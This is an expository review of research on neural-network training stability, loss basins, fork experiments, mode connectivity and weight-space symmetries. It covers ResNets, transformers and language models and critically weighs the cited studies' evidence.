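Here f(x; w) is the network's output for image x with weights w, and Jₜ(x) lists how sensitive each output was to each weight at epoch t. The approximation keeps the tangent kernel fixed, so further training can make better use of the features the network had at epoch t but can't create new ones.

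A kernel frozen at initialization performed poorly, and one frozen after three or four epochs had at most a third of that error. But the frozen kernel matched ordinary training only when Fort and colleagues waited 30 to 90 epochs to freeze it, or 15% to 45% of a 200-epoch run. The basin was fixed after only 1% or 2% of the run, so these networks acquired many of the features behind their final accuracy after that point.

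In a second comparison, Fort and colleagues continued training the children as ordinary networks, with a learning rate a hundred times lower than the parent's. For forks in the first few epochs, these children did better than the linear approximation. For later forks, both this advantage and the barrier disappeared. Once its basin is settled, a network trained at a very low learning rate behaves much like one with fixed features, though at normal learning rates the features continue to develop.

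### Whether commitment happens at one moment

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tested the idea that a network enters a basin of the loss landscape at its commitment point and then descends to the bottom, and found that only part of this idea is right.

Yunis trained many children from one checkpoint, more than 300 for a LeNet, and averaged the weights of several at a time in random proportions. If the fork was late enough, these averages nearly always had a lower training loss than the children, which shows that the bowl lies between the finished networks. The children spread out in as many independent directions as their number allowed, so the region between them is large and has no obvious thin dimension.

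But Yunis could not detect the moment when a run enters a basin. In a bowl the loss curves upward in every direction, so Yunis looked for directions in which it curved downward. There were nearly always some, but the downward curvature was slight, and its relative size hardly changed at the commitment point. Yunis also took two possible next steps of SGD and checked whether the loss between them was bowl-shaped. It almost always was, usually even before the fork step from which the children shared a basin. Yunis concludes that the paths toward different basins probably separate gradually, but adds that measurements at more closely spaced steps might still reveal a transition.

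Later experiments in the same thesis suggest that siblings share some of the directions that their weights stretch most. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the directions this matrix stretches most (its top singular vectors) settle early in training. Children in the same basin shared a small number of these directions, but children in different basins did not. Yunis also trained networks with different early histories on the same data order from the fork step onward. These networks shared neither the directions nor a basin, so a common data order was not enough to produce either.

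The same directions may explain the link with pruning. Removing the weights closest to zero preserved many more of a layer's top directions than removing an equal number at random. A subnetwork that keeps these directions might also keep whatever makes the full network stable. This explanation is plausible but based on correlations, since Yunis did not change the directions directly to see whether the basin changed too.

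Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found another sign that a network continues to settle after the loss barrier is gone. They repeated the forks with ResNet-20 and the much deeper ResNet-110, and measured both the loss and its curvature (how sharply the loss rises around a point) along the line between the children. SGD noise pushes a network from sharply curved regions toward flatter ones, even if the loss is the same. In a simplified model, this acts like an extra loss proportional to T ln g, where g is the curvature and T is the noise strength.

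Along the line between the children, the loss varied more than the curvature for early forks, but less for later ones. Children with almost no loss barrier between them could therefore still be separated by a sharply curved region that noisy training would be unlikely to cross. Di Carlo and colleagues observed the push only on curved paths between independently trained networks, using a version of SGD that had to stay near the path, so its importance between children is inferred from the curvature.

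### Siblings in one basin still disagree

Fort and colleagues also measured how differently the finished children labeled the test images. In ResNet-20, the barrier vanished for forks made after two or three epochs. Among forks made after that point, later ones produced children that agreed more closely. Training after the commitment point therefore still affected how the network would label some images, even though the basin was already fixed.

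Weaker noise and shorter training can't explain this decline, because Fort and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and trained all the children until the disagreement between them leveled off.

The evidence for a steady decline is still weaker than the evidence for early basins. The error bars show how much the disagreement fluctuated over the last 25 epochs of training, so they don't show how much parents differ from one another. Elsewhere in the paper, Fort and colleagues describe distances between children of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, again at a constant learning rate, as falling early and then staying constant.

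Frankle and colleagues had also counted the images that siblings labeled differently. In the full networks, the count was about the same for nearly all fork steps and had no visible relation to stability. But siblings of pruned ResNet-20s disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images when the weights were reset to step 0, and on only about 350 when they were reset to a step at which the subnetwork was stable. The stable subnetworks were also more accurate, but that explains only part of the drop, since disagreement still falls from about 0.53 to 0.22 with the correction for accuracy that Fort and colleagues use.

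The two groups disagree about how the labels that full networks assign depend on the fork step, but they agree that siblings in one basin still label some images differently.

In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) measured the remaining variety by how much accuracy improved when they averaged the predictions of several networks. Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes. On CIFAR-100, a single ResNet-20 was right 73.4% of the time, and an average of five independent ones was right 78.2% of the time. An average of five children forked after the commitment point was right 75.9% of the time, about half the independent networks' gain. In the other experiments, which used two more image datasets and a second network architecture, the children's gain was between about half and three quarters of the independent networks' gain.

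Variety within a basin also fell with later forks, which supports Fort and colleagues' findings. But these child runs trained only for the remaining epochs, so those forked later had less time to diverge.

Hepburn and colleagues compared networks' mistakes and found that ResNets and VGGs from one basin made the same wrong prediction about twice as often as networks with different initial weights. The comparison is imperfect because the networks from one basin were mixtures of two copies trained on different halves of the data. The result still agrees with the averaging results, which also showed less variety within a basin than between basins.

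Yunis looked for the training images that every child of a checkpoint got right. This set was far smaller than the set any one child got right, and the set that the children of every checkpoint got right was smaller still. This measure exaggerates the disagreement, because a single mistake by any child removes an image from the shared set. If ten networks each made independent mistakes on 10% of the images, all ten would be right on only 35%, although any two would both be right on 81%.

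How much a basin restricts a network's behavior also depends on what the network trains on next. Lion and colleagues forked a parent after its commitment point and trained each child partly to imitate a different network from another basin. The children remained in their parent's basin, but averaging their predictions gave 77.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, close to the 78.2% of independent networks. Much of the improvement came from the individual children, whose accuracy rose to 75.3%. Averaging added 2.2 points to that, compared with 3.2 points for independent networks that also learned by imitation. The children were therefore still less varied than independent networks, but they learned much of what the other networks had learned without leaving their basin.

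## Forks that differ by one controlled change to the weights

When children with fresh SGD noise end in different basins, the parent may have been so unstable that almost any difference would have separated them, or it may have been fairly stable and thousands of differing batches gradually pushed the children apart.

Kwok and colleagues distinguish these explanations by changing one copy's weights once, at step k, and removing all later noise. Because they choose the size of the change, they can also measure differences in stability among networks that are all stable to ordinary SGD noise.

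A single push should separate the copies less than fresh noise does, because fresh noise adds a new push at every step. Kwok and colleagues ran both kinds of fork and found that when they scaled the push to match one step of SGD noise, the barriers were a lower bound on those from fresh noise.

### The size and direction of the push

To make the vector ε in the push σε, Kwok and colleagues choose a raw direction ε̂ and rescale it:

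ε = s ε̂ / ‖ε̂‖,

where s is the expected length of the initial weight vector, counting only the weights they change. A given σ therefore means a push of the same length at every fork step, even though gradients grow and shrink during training.

For a batch perturbation, ε̂ is the gradient on the extra batch, which tests directions that training is likely to take. A Gaussian perturbation tests directions in general. Each entry of its ε̂ has mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit that the weight feeds. This matches the variance of the initial weights in each layer, so no layer is perturbed disproportionately.

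### One weight at the start, a tenth of the network later

The main experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 25,000 training steps. The learning rate rose for the first 2% of the run and then fell steadily. At initialization, a batch perturbation with σ = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the size of the initial weights, produced a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then applied perturbations of this strength to fewer and fewer weights. Perturbing a single weight, about one in a million, was still enough, even though that change is well below the noise from ordinary hardware.

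The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them at step 125, 0.5% of the way through training. The network itself had become more stable. A shorter remaining run or a lower learning rate can't explain the smaller barriers, because nearly all of training was still ahead and the learning rate was still rising toward its peak.

Halfway through training, only pushes of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier. This later gain in stability is harder to interpret, because by then the learning rate had fallen to about half its peak and the copies had only half the run left to separate.

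Stability to a single push therefore grew throughout training, and no one step stands out as the point where ResNet-20's basin becomes fixed. That point depends on the size of the push. Frankle and colleagues found that it comes a few percent of the way into training, which applies to pushes as strong as continual SGD noise.

The direction of the push also mattered, except at initialization, when Gaussian and batch pushes both produced high barriers. Later in training, the network withstood Gaussian pushes better than batch pushes of the same size. Kwok and colleagues warn that results from forks with SGD noise may not carry over to other disturbances.

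The separated copies also seem to compute different things. Reordering one copy's units to match the other's did not lower the barrier, although a better matching method might. The distance between the copies' internal representations, measured by Angular CKA, rose with the barrier. When Kwok and colleagues averaged the two copies' predictions, accuracy was higher for pairs further apart on this measure.

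### The same effect in predictions

In an earlier experiment, Summers and Dinneen (2021, *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*) measured how much a minimal change at the start affects a network's answers. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 many times, changing only the last binary digit of one initial weight. In one pair of runs, the weight differed by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch and by 10.4 points after three, but finished at 90.0% and 90.1%.

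Across 100 such runs, pairs of trained networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% for pairs with different initial weights, data order, augmentation and hardware noise. The initial weights therefore had almost no influence on which images the networks labeled differently. The same comparison gave 20.6% and 20.7% for a ResNet on ImageNet, but 0.30% and 0.56% for a small network on MNIST, where the initial weights did have some influence.

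In linear models, which have no hidden layers, changing one digit never altered a test prediction. Adding one hidden layer was enough to produce the instability.

Summers and Dinneen also delayed the noise, training 100 identical copies for some number of epochs before letting the data order or another source of randomness vary. The spread in final accuracy was nearly as large when the noise began after 50 of the 500 epochs as when it began at the start, and it declined only gradually for later starts. In experiments by Frankle and colleagues, ResNet-20 became stable to SGD noise after about 3% of training. A network's exact accuracy therefore appears to become fixed much later than its basin, although the networks and training recipes differ and Summers and Dinneen did not measure barriers. This fits the evidence that siblings in one basin still label some images differently.

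### Changing the training recipe

Kwok and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiment with several recipes:

| Change | Effect on stability to one push |
|---|---|
| Warm-up over 20% of training instead of 2% | More stable |
| Wider network with 8 layers instead of 20 | More stable, the best single change |
| Adam-type optimizer instead of SGD | Less stable |
| Batch of 512 images instead of 128 | More stable in the main text, less stable in the appendix |
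| Weight decay (a constant pull of the weights toward zero) | Less stable in the main text, slightly more stable in the appendix |
| Wider network and longer warm-up together | More stable than either change alone |

The paper contradicts itself about batch size and weight decay. Other studies support the main text on batch size. They include Hepburn and colleagues' experiments and *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023), a study of copies trained with different SGD noise.

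But a larger batch helps in those experiments partly because it averages out the differences between the children's data. Kwok and colleagues' copies see identical data, so that explanation doesn't apply to them. Their large-batch networks also trained for 10,000 steps instead of 25,000, or about 102 passes through the data instead of 64. It remains unclear whether batch size changes the stability of the network itself.

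None of these recipes removed the instability at initialization. Even the wide network with a long warm-up had barriers when Kwok and colleagues pushed its weights at step 0. Their claim that instability near initialization is universal is too strong. LeNet on MNIST was stable to SGD noise from step 0 in Frankle and colleagues' experiments, and if a single push is a lower bound on that noise, LeNet should withstand small pushes too.

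### How far the comparison with chaos goes

The title *The Butterfly Effect* alludes to chaos. In a chaotic system, as *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) defines it, nearby trajectories separate exponentially in time. The rate of separation is the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If the weights behaved this way, the distance between two copies t steps after a push would be roughly

‖θₜ − θ′ₜ‖ ≈ ‖σε‖ e^(λt).

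The formula follows from how one step of SGD changes a very small difference δ between the copies. The step turns δ into (I − ηH)δ, where η is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss. Along a direction with curvature h, this multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. The difference therefore grows if h is negative or larger than 2/η, which is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1. Repeating such steps makes it grow exponentially.

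The formula also predicts that a push 1,000 times smaller leaves the copies 1,000 times closer together. Kwok and colleagues found instead that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially during training, and that pushes of different sizes produced nearly indistinguishable curves.

This limits the comparison with chaos, but tiny differences could still grow exponentially for a short time and then level off, in which case the size of the initial change would soon stop mattering. The one-bit change led to a 10-point gap in accuracy within three epochs, which shows that early growth can be very fast.

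Training can be chaotic in the strict sense in small systems. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) reports a positive Lyapunov exponent for a network with four weights and eight training examples, trained without randomness. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) reports that the outcome of training a three-layer network on two classes of CIFAR-10 depended on the initial weights in a fractal pattern, whose fine structure makes the outcome hard to predict from those weights.

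The learning rate strongly affects how sensitive training is to small changes to the weights. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), the share of starting points with a positive local exponent, which indicates this sensitivity, approached 100% at the learning rates where networks learned fastest. Training can therefore be efficient even when it is sensitive to small changes.

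### Single changes during language-model pretraining

Two studies from 2026 apply this design to language models. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained pairs of GPT-2 models with 124 million weights. The two models in a pair were identical for the first 199 of 9,536 steps. At step 200, one model saw a different text in one of the batch's 256 rows. All later batches were the same for both models. Swapping the row changed the gradient by about 2%, so this is close to a very small batch perturbation.

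The finished models were far apart in weight space, at 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. But the barrier between them was only 0.15 nats (the usual unit of a language model's loss), compared with 4.9 nats between seeds. Speck and Shepard conclude that the text moved the model within its basin. The barrier is small but not zero, and it seems smaller next to the barrier between seeds because mixtures of models from different seeds have very high loss.

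A single early passage of random characters moved the final weights about as far as one of fluent English. Fifty steps after seeing an English passage, models predicted it about 0.04 nats better than models that had not seen it, with an improvement in all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage by the end of training. The shift in the weights, by contrast, was tiny after fifty steps and had reached 92% of its final size by about the middle of the run.

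Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, forked a language model with 77 million weights at ten points in a 5,000-step run. They changed either the weights or one of the AdamW optimizer's two running averages (of past gradients and of their squares). A change of one part in 100,000 to either average separated the copies about as much as the same relative change to the weights.

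The effect depended strongly on the fork step. When Liu and colleagues changed the weights at step 2,000, the two copies disagreed on about 27% of tokens 1,000 steps later, compared with 1% to 1.5% for copies forked at step 4,000. At 200 steps after the step-2,000 fork, the copies chose a different most likely next token in 35.7% of cases. They also gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions, though their average loss stayed almost the same. On 200 questions from one benchmark, 28 answers changed but accuracy stayed at 56.0% because the gains and losses canceled out.

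The step of greatest sensitivity varied between seeds, from 1,500 to 3,500. This peak need not conflict with the steady growth of stability in ResNet-20, because Liu and colleagues measured how quickly predictions separate over a fixed number of steps, while Kwok and colleagues measured barriers between finished networks. A model's predictions could be very sensitive at step 2,000 even if its basin is already fixed.

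Much of the pattern also follows the learning rate, which fell by more than two thirds between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Across the ten forks, the final separation of the copies' updates correlated at 0.98 with the learning rate and at 0.64 with the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues designed. They argue that the effect doesn't depend on the speed of training, since it also appeared at 80% of the usual learning rate. But the learning rate in that run was still higher in the middle than near the end, so the run doesn't test whether the learning rate explains the pattern.

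The effect was weaker when Liu and colleagues started from an existing checkpoint of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights, and trained it further. The copies disagreed on 2.3% of tokens, but about a third of the texts they generated still differed, since one changed token alters the context for every token after it.

### Fine-tuning from more or less pretrained models

If stability grows during training, a heavily pretrained network should be very stable when fine-tuned. Kwok and colleagues found that this held in small vision models but not always in language models.

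They pretrained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, or the reverse. Fine-tuning from late checkpoints was much more stable than training from random weights, while networks given only 0.24% of the pretraining behaved more like untrained ones. With full pretraining on CIFAR-100, perturbations of up to 1% of the initial scale produced no measurable barrier between the copies, but their weights still moved apart. A perturbation with σ = 0.00001 at the start of fine-tuning left the copies 39.4 units apart, and one 1,000 times larger left them 40.4 units apart. The two copies in each pair stayed in the same basin, so even a stable network's exact weights were far from fixed.

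Kwok and colleagues tested language models by fine-tuning MultiBERT, a set of reproductions of BERT with public checkpoints, on five language tasks. They started from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining. Earlier pushes during fine-tuning always led to larger barriers, as in vision, but longer pretraining did not consistently lower the barriers. On two tasks, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), the 2,000,000-step checkpoint had the largest barriers.

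OLMo-1B showed a similar trend on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it from checkpoints after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the later checkpoints had higher barriers. Vision transformers, which process images with the kind of architecture common in language models, showed a hint of the same effect. One with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times higher than a model of the same size without it.

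Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may overfit the model to its pretraining data and make it brittle. As evidence, they note that the last MultiBERT checkpoint was less accurate on QNLI and RTE before fine-tuning. That evidence is weak because the scores were between 44% and 54% on tasks where guessing gets about 50%, and after fine-tuning the last checkpoint was the most accurate on both. Each fine-tuning result is also an average of only two runs.

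The reversal still matters for interpreting early commitment, because a checkpoint can be stable when pretraining continues from it but unstable when training on a new task starts from it. Fine-tuning changes the loss, so forked runs can end up in different basins even if continued pretraining would have led them to the same one.

### Changing the data while holding the noise fixed

A single push is a mild test because both copies then train on the same data. When Hepburn and colleagues gave the copies different images with matching labels, in batches of 32, the copies of most deep networks ended in different basins, while those of networks with one hidden layer did not. The researchers interpret the data difference as another source of gradient noise.

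A small change in preprocessing could also decide the outcome. Simple networks trained on halves of CIFAR-10 stayed in one basin when the pixel values were centered on zero, but separated when they ran from 0 to 1. Adding batch normalization restored the shared basin. The copies shared only their initial weights, so these experiments don't show how quickly a network becomes stable to a change of data.

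### What training remembers of its starting weights

Stability to small pushes leaves open how much a large difference at the start affects the result. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of 25 different overall sizes, with ten seeds for each. They define initialization memory as

memory = max A(s) − min A(s),

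where A(s) is the average test accuracy for starting scale s.

With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128, the memory was 26.5 percentage points. Average accuracy ranged from about 85% for the smallest initial weights to 59% for the largest, although the networks classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly at every scale. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 made almost no difference. With Adam the memory was 4.3 points, and two other modern optimizers gave similar values. With a well-tuned SGD recipe (high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and augmentation), the memory was 0.0 points and accuracy was 94.2%.

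Das and colleagues explain the difference with a network of two weights, a and c, and the loss (acx − y)². If training takes infinitely small steps, D = a² − c² never changes, so the final weights always carry a trace of the initial ones. With a real step of size η, the new value is

D′ = (1 − η²G²)D, where G = 2x(acx − y).

The trace therefore fades at a rate that depends on η², so it fades very slowly when the learning rate is low. Weight decay shrinks D directly, at a rate proportional to η. For SGD in larger networks, Das and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on the sum of η² over all steps, divided by the batch size. This quantity was about 0.0007 for the 300-epoch runs and only 0.012 after 5,000 epochs. At a learning rate ten times higher and with batches of 16, it reached 4.7, and the memory fell to 9.7 points. The formula comes from simple models, so it is a guide for ResNets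 rather than a proven result.

This experiment is not a fork, because the runs never share a checkpoint after initialization and differ in the scale of all their weights from the first step. It also compares average accuracies, so it can't show whether two particular networks end in the same basin or make the same mistakes. It does show that the training recipe can determine whether an early difference lasts. The starting scale fixed much of the network's eventual accuracy under low-rate SGD but none of it under the tuned recipe.

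The results for Adam show why researchers need to specify which outcome they mean. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, Adam made ResNet-20 more sensitive to a small change in its weights, but in those of Das and colleagues, it largely removed the effect of the starting scale. These findings can both be true if Adam produces similarly accurate networks from very different starting points, while tiny differences determine which basin each network ends up in.

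## What a loss barrier between two networks does and does not show

Most fork experiments report loss barriers, and interpreting them depends on inferring that networks with a barrier between them have learned different things and that networks without one have learned the same thing. Neither inference holds in general, and there are counterexamples to both in networks with only two or three weights.

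### A barrier between identical functions

Take a network with two hidden units that computes

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x),

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For x = 3 the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0, so the output is 3. For x = −3 the output is 0 − 3 = −3. The network therefore computes f(x) = x. Now swap its two units and average the weights of the two versions:

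| Network | Unit 1 (weight in, weight out) | Unit 2 (weight in, weight out) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x |
| Units swapped | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x |
| Average | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A loss barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by two weights in turn computes x when both weights are 1, and also when both are −1. A weighted average of these two networks' weights, with a share α from the first, gives a network that computes (2α − 1)²x. If the target is x, the error is zero at both ends and highest at the midpoint, where the network outputs 0 for every input.

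The same thing happens in large networks. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weights of two successive layers, φ the function that each unit applies to its input, and P a reordering of the units between the layers. Then

W₂Pᵀφ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPφ(W₁x) = W₂φ(W₁x),

so the reordering has no effect on the output. A layer of 64 units has 64! possible orders, or about 10⁸⁹. Training is equally likely to reach any of them. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, point out that reordering the units of a random initial network and then training it in the same way gives the same final network, reordered. Both starting points are equally probable.

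As with reordering, one can rescale a relu network's weights without changing its output, for example by multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, prove that such rescaling can make the barrier between two perfect solutions as large as one likes. For example, a unit with incoming weight 10 and outgoing weight 0.1 multiplies a positive input by 1, and so does a unit with those weights swapped. Averaging the two units gives weights of 5.05 and 5.05, which multiply the input by 25.5. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the barrier is bounded if the weights are bounded, and suggest that SGD reaches only a small part of the possible solutions. Extreme rescaling is therefore probably rare in practice.

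### Matching the units before measuring

In 2021 Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that differences in the order of their units account for most loss barriers between separately trained networks. According to *Model Merging*, the conjecture is that most solutions belong to a set of networks whose units can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of the networks.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa tested this idea in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) with three ways of finding a good order:

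- **Activation matching** runs both networks on the same examples and pairs the units that respond most alike. This is a standard assignment problem, and a computer can solve it exactly.
- **Weight matching** pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights, and needs no data. The best order in one layer depends on the order in the next, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time and may miss the best overall match.
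- **A learned order** comes from directly minimizing the loss of the mixed network.

With these methods, Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between independently trained ResNets, but the networks had to be very wide. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) describes the successful ones as 16 to 32 times the standard width. In its own experiments, large barriers remained at one and two times the standard width.

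Some of the remaining barrier comes from the mixing itself. Suppose two matched units have signals with the same variance s² and a correlation of r. The average of the two signals has variance s²(1 + r)/2, which is only 0.7s² if r is 0.4. If the signals shrink in layer after layer, the mixed network can fail even if both originals had learned much the same features. Jordan and colleagues reduced barriers further by rescaling the units' signals in the mixed network, and extended the results to networks with batch normalization and networks with no normalization. A barrier can therefore depend on whether the experimenter rescales the signals.

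Transformers, the architecture of most language models, have more symmetries than simple reordering. Part of a transformer uses only the product of two weight matrices, so one can multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse. One can also rotate the main signal that runs through the network, provided that every layer rotates its weights to match. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, searched over these transformations for ones that lowered the loss of mixtures near the midpoint. They trained small six-layer networks from different random weights and measured these loss barriers:

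| Networks | No matching | Learned reordering only | Reordering and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 models, text from books | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

The search never changes what either network computes, so the original barriers between the vision transformers came entirely from how each network's weights represented its function. For the language models, it's unclear whether the remaining barrier of 0.41 comes from a real difference between the networks or from an imperfect search.

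*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, goes too far in saying that Ainsworth and colleagues largely confirmed the conjecture and that the landscape may amount to a single basin once one allows for symmetry. Sharma and colleagues argue in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) that the experiments support only the weaker claim that any two networks can be connected by reordering the neurons in one of them. The order that fits network B to network A may differ from the order that fits it to network C, whereas a single basin would need one order for each network that works with all the others at once. Sharma and colleagues did find that barriers among three networks fall as the networks get wider, so the stronger claim may hold for very wide ones.

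Researchers have proved only in simple cases that matching two networks' neurons removes the loss barrier between them. According to Zhao and colleagues, *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (Ferbach and colleagues, 2023) proves this with high probability for wide two-layer networks trained with SGD. Entezari and colleagues had already proved it for two-layer networks at random initialization. Randomly initialized networks have not learned anything, so the absence of a barrier after matching does not by itself show that two networks have learned the same thing.

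Kiss and colleagues found further evidence of this in networks with matched units. They trained 100 ResNet-20s at each of several widths, matched them in 50 pairs and measured accuracy along the line between each pair. At 16 times the standard width, moving 10% of the way from one network to the other raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. The same move between unmatched networks lowered it by 0.07 points, and an equally long move in a random direction made almost no difference. The gain grew to about 1.5 points when they removed 95% of the weights, which cut average accuracy from about 94.5% to 74.6%. Accuracy would be constant along the line if the matched networks and all their mixtures computed the same function, so the networks evidently still differ in ways that help when combined. An error barrier depends only on the worst point on the line, so it doesn't reflect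 these gains.

### Why reordering is a smaller worry for forks

All of these networks started from different random weights. The children of a fork inherit their parent's units in the same order, so reordering could cause a barrier between them only if units exchanged roles in one child after the fork. This is most plausible near initialization, when the units have barely acquired roles. Sharma and colleagues found that a single reordering aligns two networks at every step of training, though Kwok and colleagues cite the same study as finding that the best order is least stable early on.

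Kwok and colleagues found that weight matching did not lower the barriers between network copies that differed by one perturbation. The same method usually lowers barriers between independently initialized networks at least somewhat, so they conclude that the perturbation led to real differences in function.

The matching result is weaker evidence than it appears because the networks had only about a million weights. Kiss and colleagues found that independently trained ResNet-20s of roughly the same width also keep large barriers after matching, so the algorithm could have missed an order of the neurons that lowers the barrier. Repeating the fork experiment at 16 times the standard width, where matching works, would be a better test. For now, a barrier between children is fairly good evidence that they compute different functions, and much better evidence than a barrier between networks with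 different seeds.

### Curved paths

To find a curve of low loss between two networks that have a barrier on the straight line, one can bend the line toward a third set of weights, θ₁₂:

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂.

The curve runs from the first network at t = 0 to the second at t = 1. The experimenter trains θ₁₂ to keep the loss low in between.

Curved low-loss paths between networks are easy to find and reveal little about what the networks have in common. Lubana and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that a zero-loss path exists between any two perfect solutions if every layer has at least one more unit than it needs and the activation function meets certain conditions. The theorem holds regardless of how either network solves the task.

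The rescaled units from the earlier example also lie on a curve. All pairs of positive weights whose product is 1 give the same output, so one can move from (10, 0.1) through (1, 1) to (0.1, 10) without changing the loss. But a small network can have disconnected sets of solutions. Zhao and colleagues consider three single weights whose product must be 1. Either all three are positive or exactly two are negative, which gives four sets, and moving between them requires some weight to pass through zero. Adding a connection that skips the first two layers reduces the number of sets to three.

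### A flat line on the wrong data

Requiring a straight path without a barrier is stricter than allowing a curved one, but whether there is a barrier still depends on the data used to measure the loss. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal in training, and has to output their common value. The weights (1, 0) use only the first input and the weights (0, 1) only the second. Every point (α, 1 − α) on the line between them also fits the training data perfectly, so there is no barrier. But on a new example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs −1.

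Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that the apparent shape of a basin depends on the test, even around a single model. They added random noise to the weights of three language models with roughly 7 to 8 billion weights each. Benchmark scores hardly changed until the noise reached a certain level, then collapsed, and that level differed between benchmarks. In Llama and Qwen, coding ability collapsed with less noise than general language ability did, while in Mistral, safety was one of the more fragile abilities. When they instead measured a loss based on the probabilities the models assign to text, it changed smoothly, with no flat region.

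They also followed the line from Qwen2.5-7B to a version fine-tuned for ten steps on harmful examples. Safety collapsed quickly along this line, while scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge remained intact. An experimenter who measured only those abilities would have placed both models in the same basin. Studying a rule or a goal therefore requires testing models along the line on inputs where the candidate rules or goals give different results, as well as on the training data.

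### Networks that rely on different cues

Lubana and colleagues ran such tests on image classifiers. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs and made its position depend on the category, so a network could classify a photograph from the box alone. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on photographs with and without boxes, then tested them after removing the box, moving it to a random position, or replacing the photograph but leaving the box in place.

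*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* calls two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both networks' performance unaffected. Networks that relied on the box added to each image as a cue to its class were therefore dissimilar to networks that ignored it. Curved paths of low loss connected the dissimilar networks, but the straight paths between them did not stay at low loss, even after activation matching.

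Fine-tuning gave a closer comparison because the two networks had a common history. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on data with boxes that helped predict the category, then fine-tuned them on data without boxes. At low and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually had no barrier to the original and still relied on the box. At a high learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. When the box had predicted the category perfectly in the original data, a barrier appeared even at low learning rates, because the network had learned nothing else it could reuse.

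The old cue could be hard to remove. In one test, boxes had appeared in 60% of the original training images, and the researchers then fine-tuned the network at a medium learning rate on 2,500 images without boxes. It classified 75.7% of box-free photographs correctly, but when the researchers replaced the photograph and kept the box, it still predicted the box's category 83.4% of the time. They then added two terms to the loss, one that pushed the network across a barrier and one that made its internal response the same with and without a box. The new network predicted the box's category 8.75% of the time, about chance.

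Both terms were necessary. Without the barrier term, the network continued to rely on the box. Without the other term, it sometimes learned to avoid predicting the category that the box indicated. Crossing a barrier therefore changed how the network used the box but didn't ensure that the network would ignore it.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if a barrier remains between them after accounting for symmetries. Their experiments fit this, and they cite Juneja and colleagues, who found a similar link in fine-tuned language models. However, the theorem they offer in support is nearly the reverse of the conjecture. They prove that if two networks with one hidden layer rely on cues of different complexity, no reordering of neurons removes the barrier between them. Complexity here means the number of straight-line pieces needed to separate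 the categories.

The proof compares which units are active on each example. If there is no barrier between two perfect solutions, their matched units must be active on the same examples. Units that detect a simple cue are active on a different share of the examples from units that detect a complicated one, so they can't all match. This would justify inferring from a shared basin that two networks use equally complex cues, but not that they use the same cue. It also doesn't prove the conjecture, which assumes there is a barrier.

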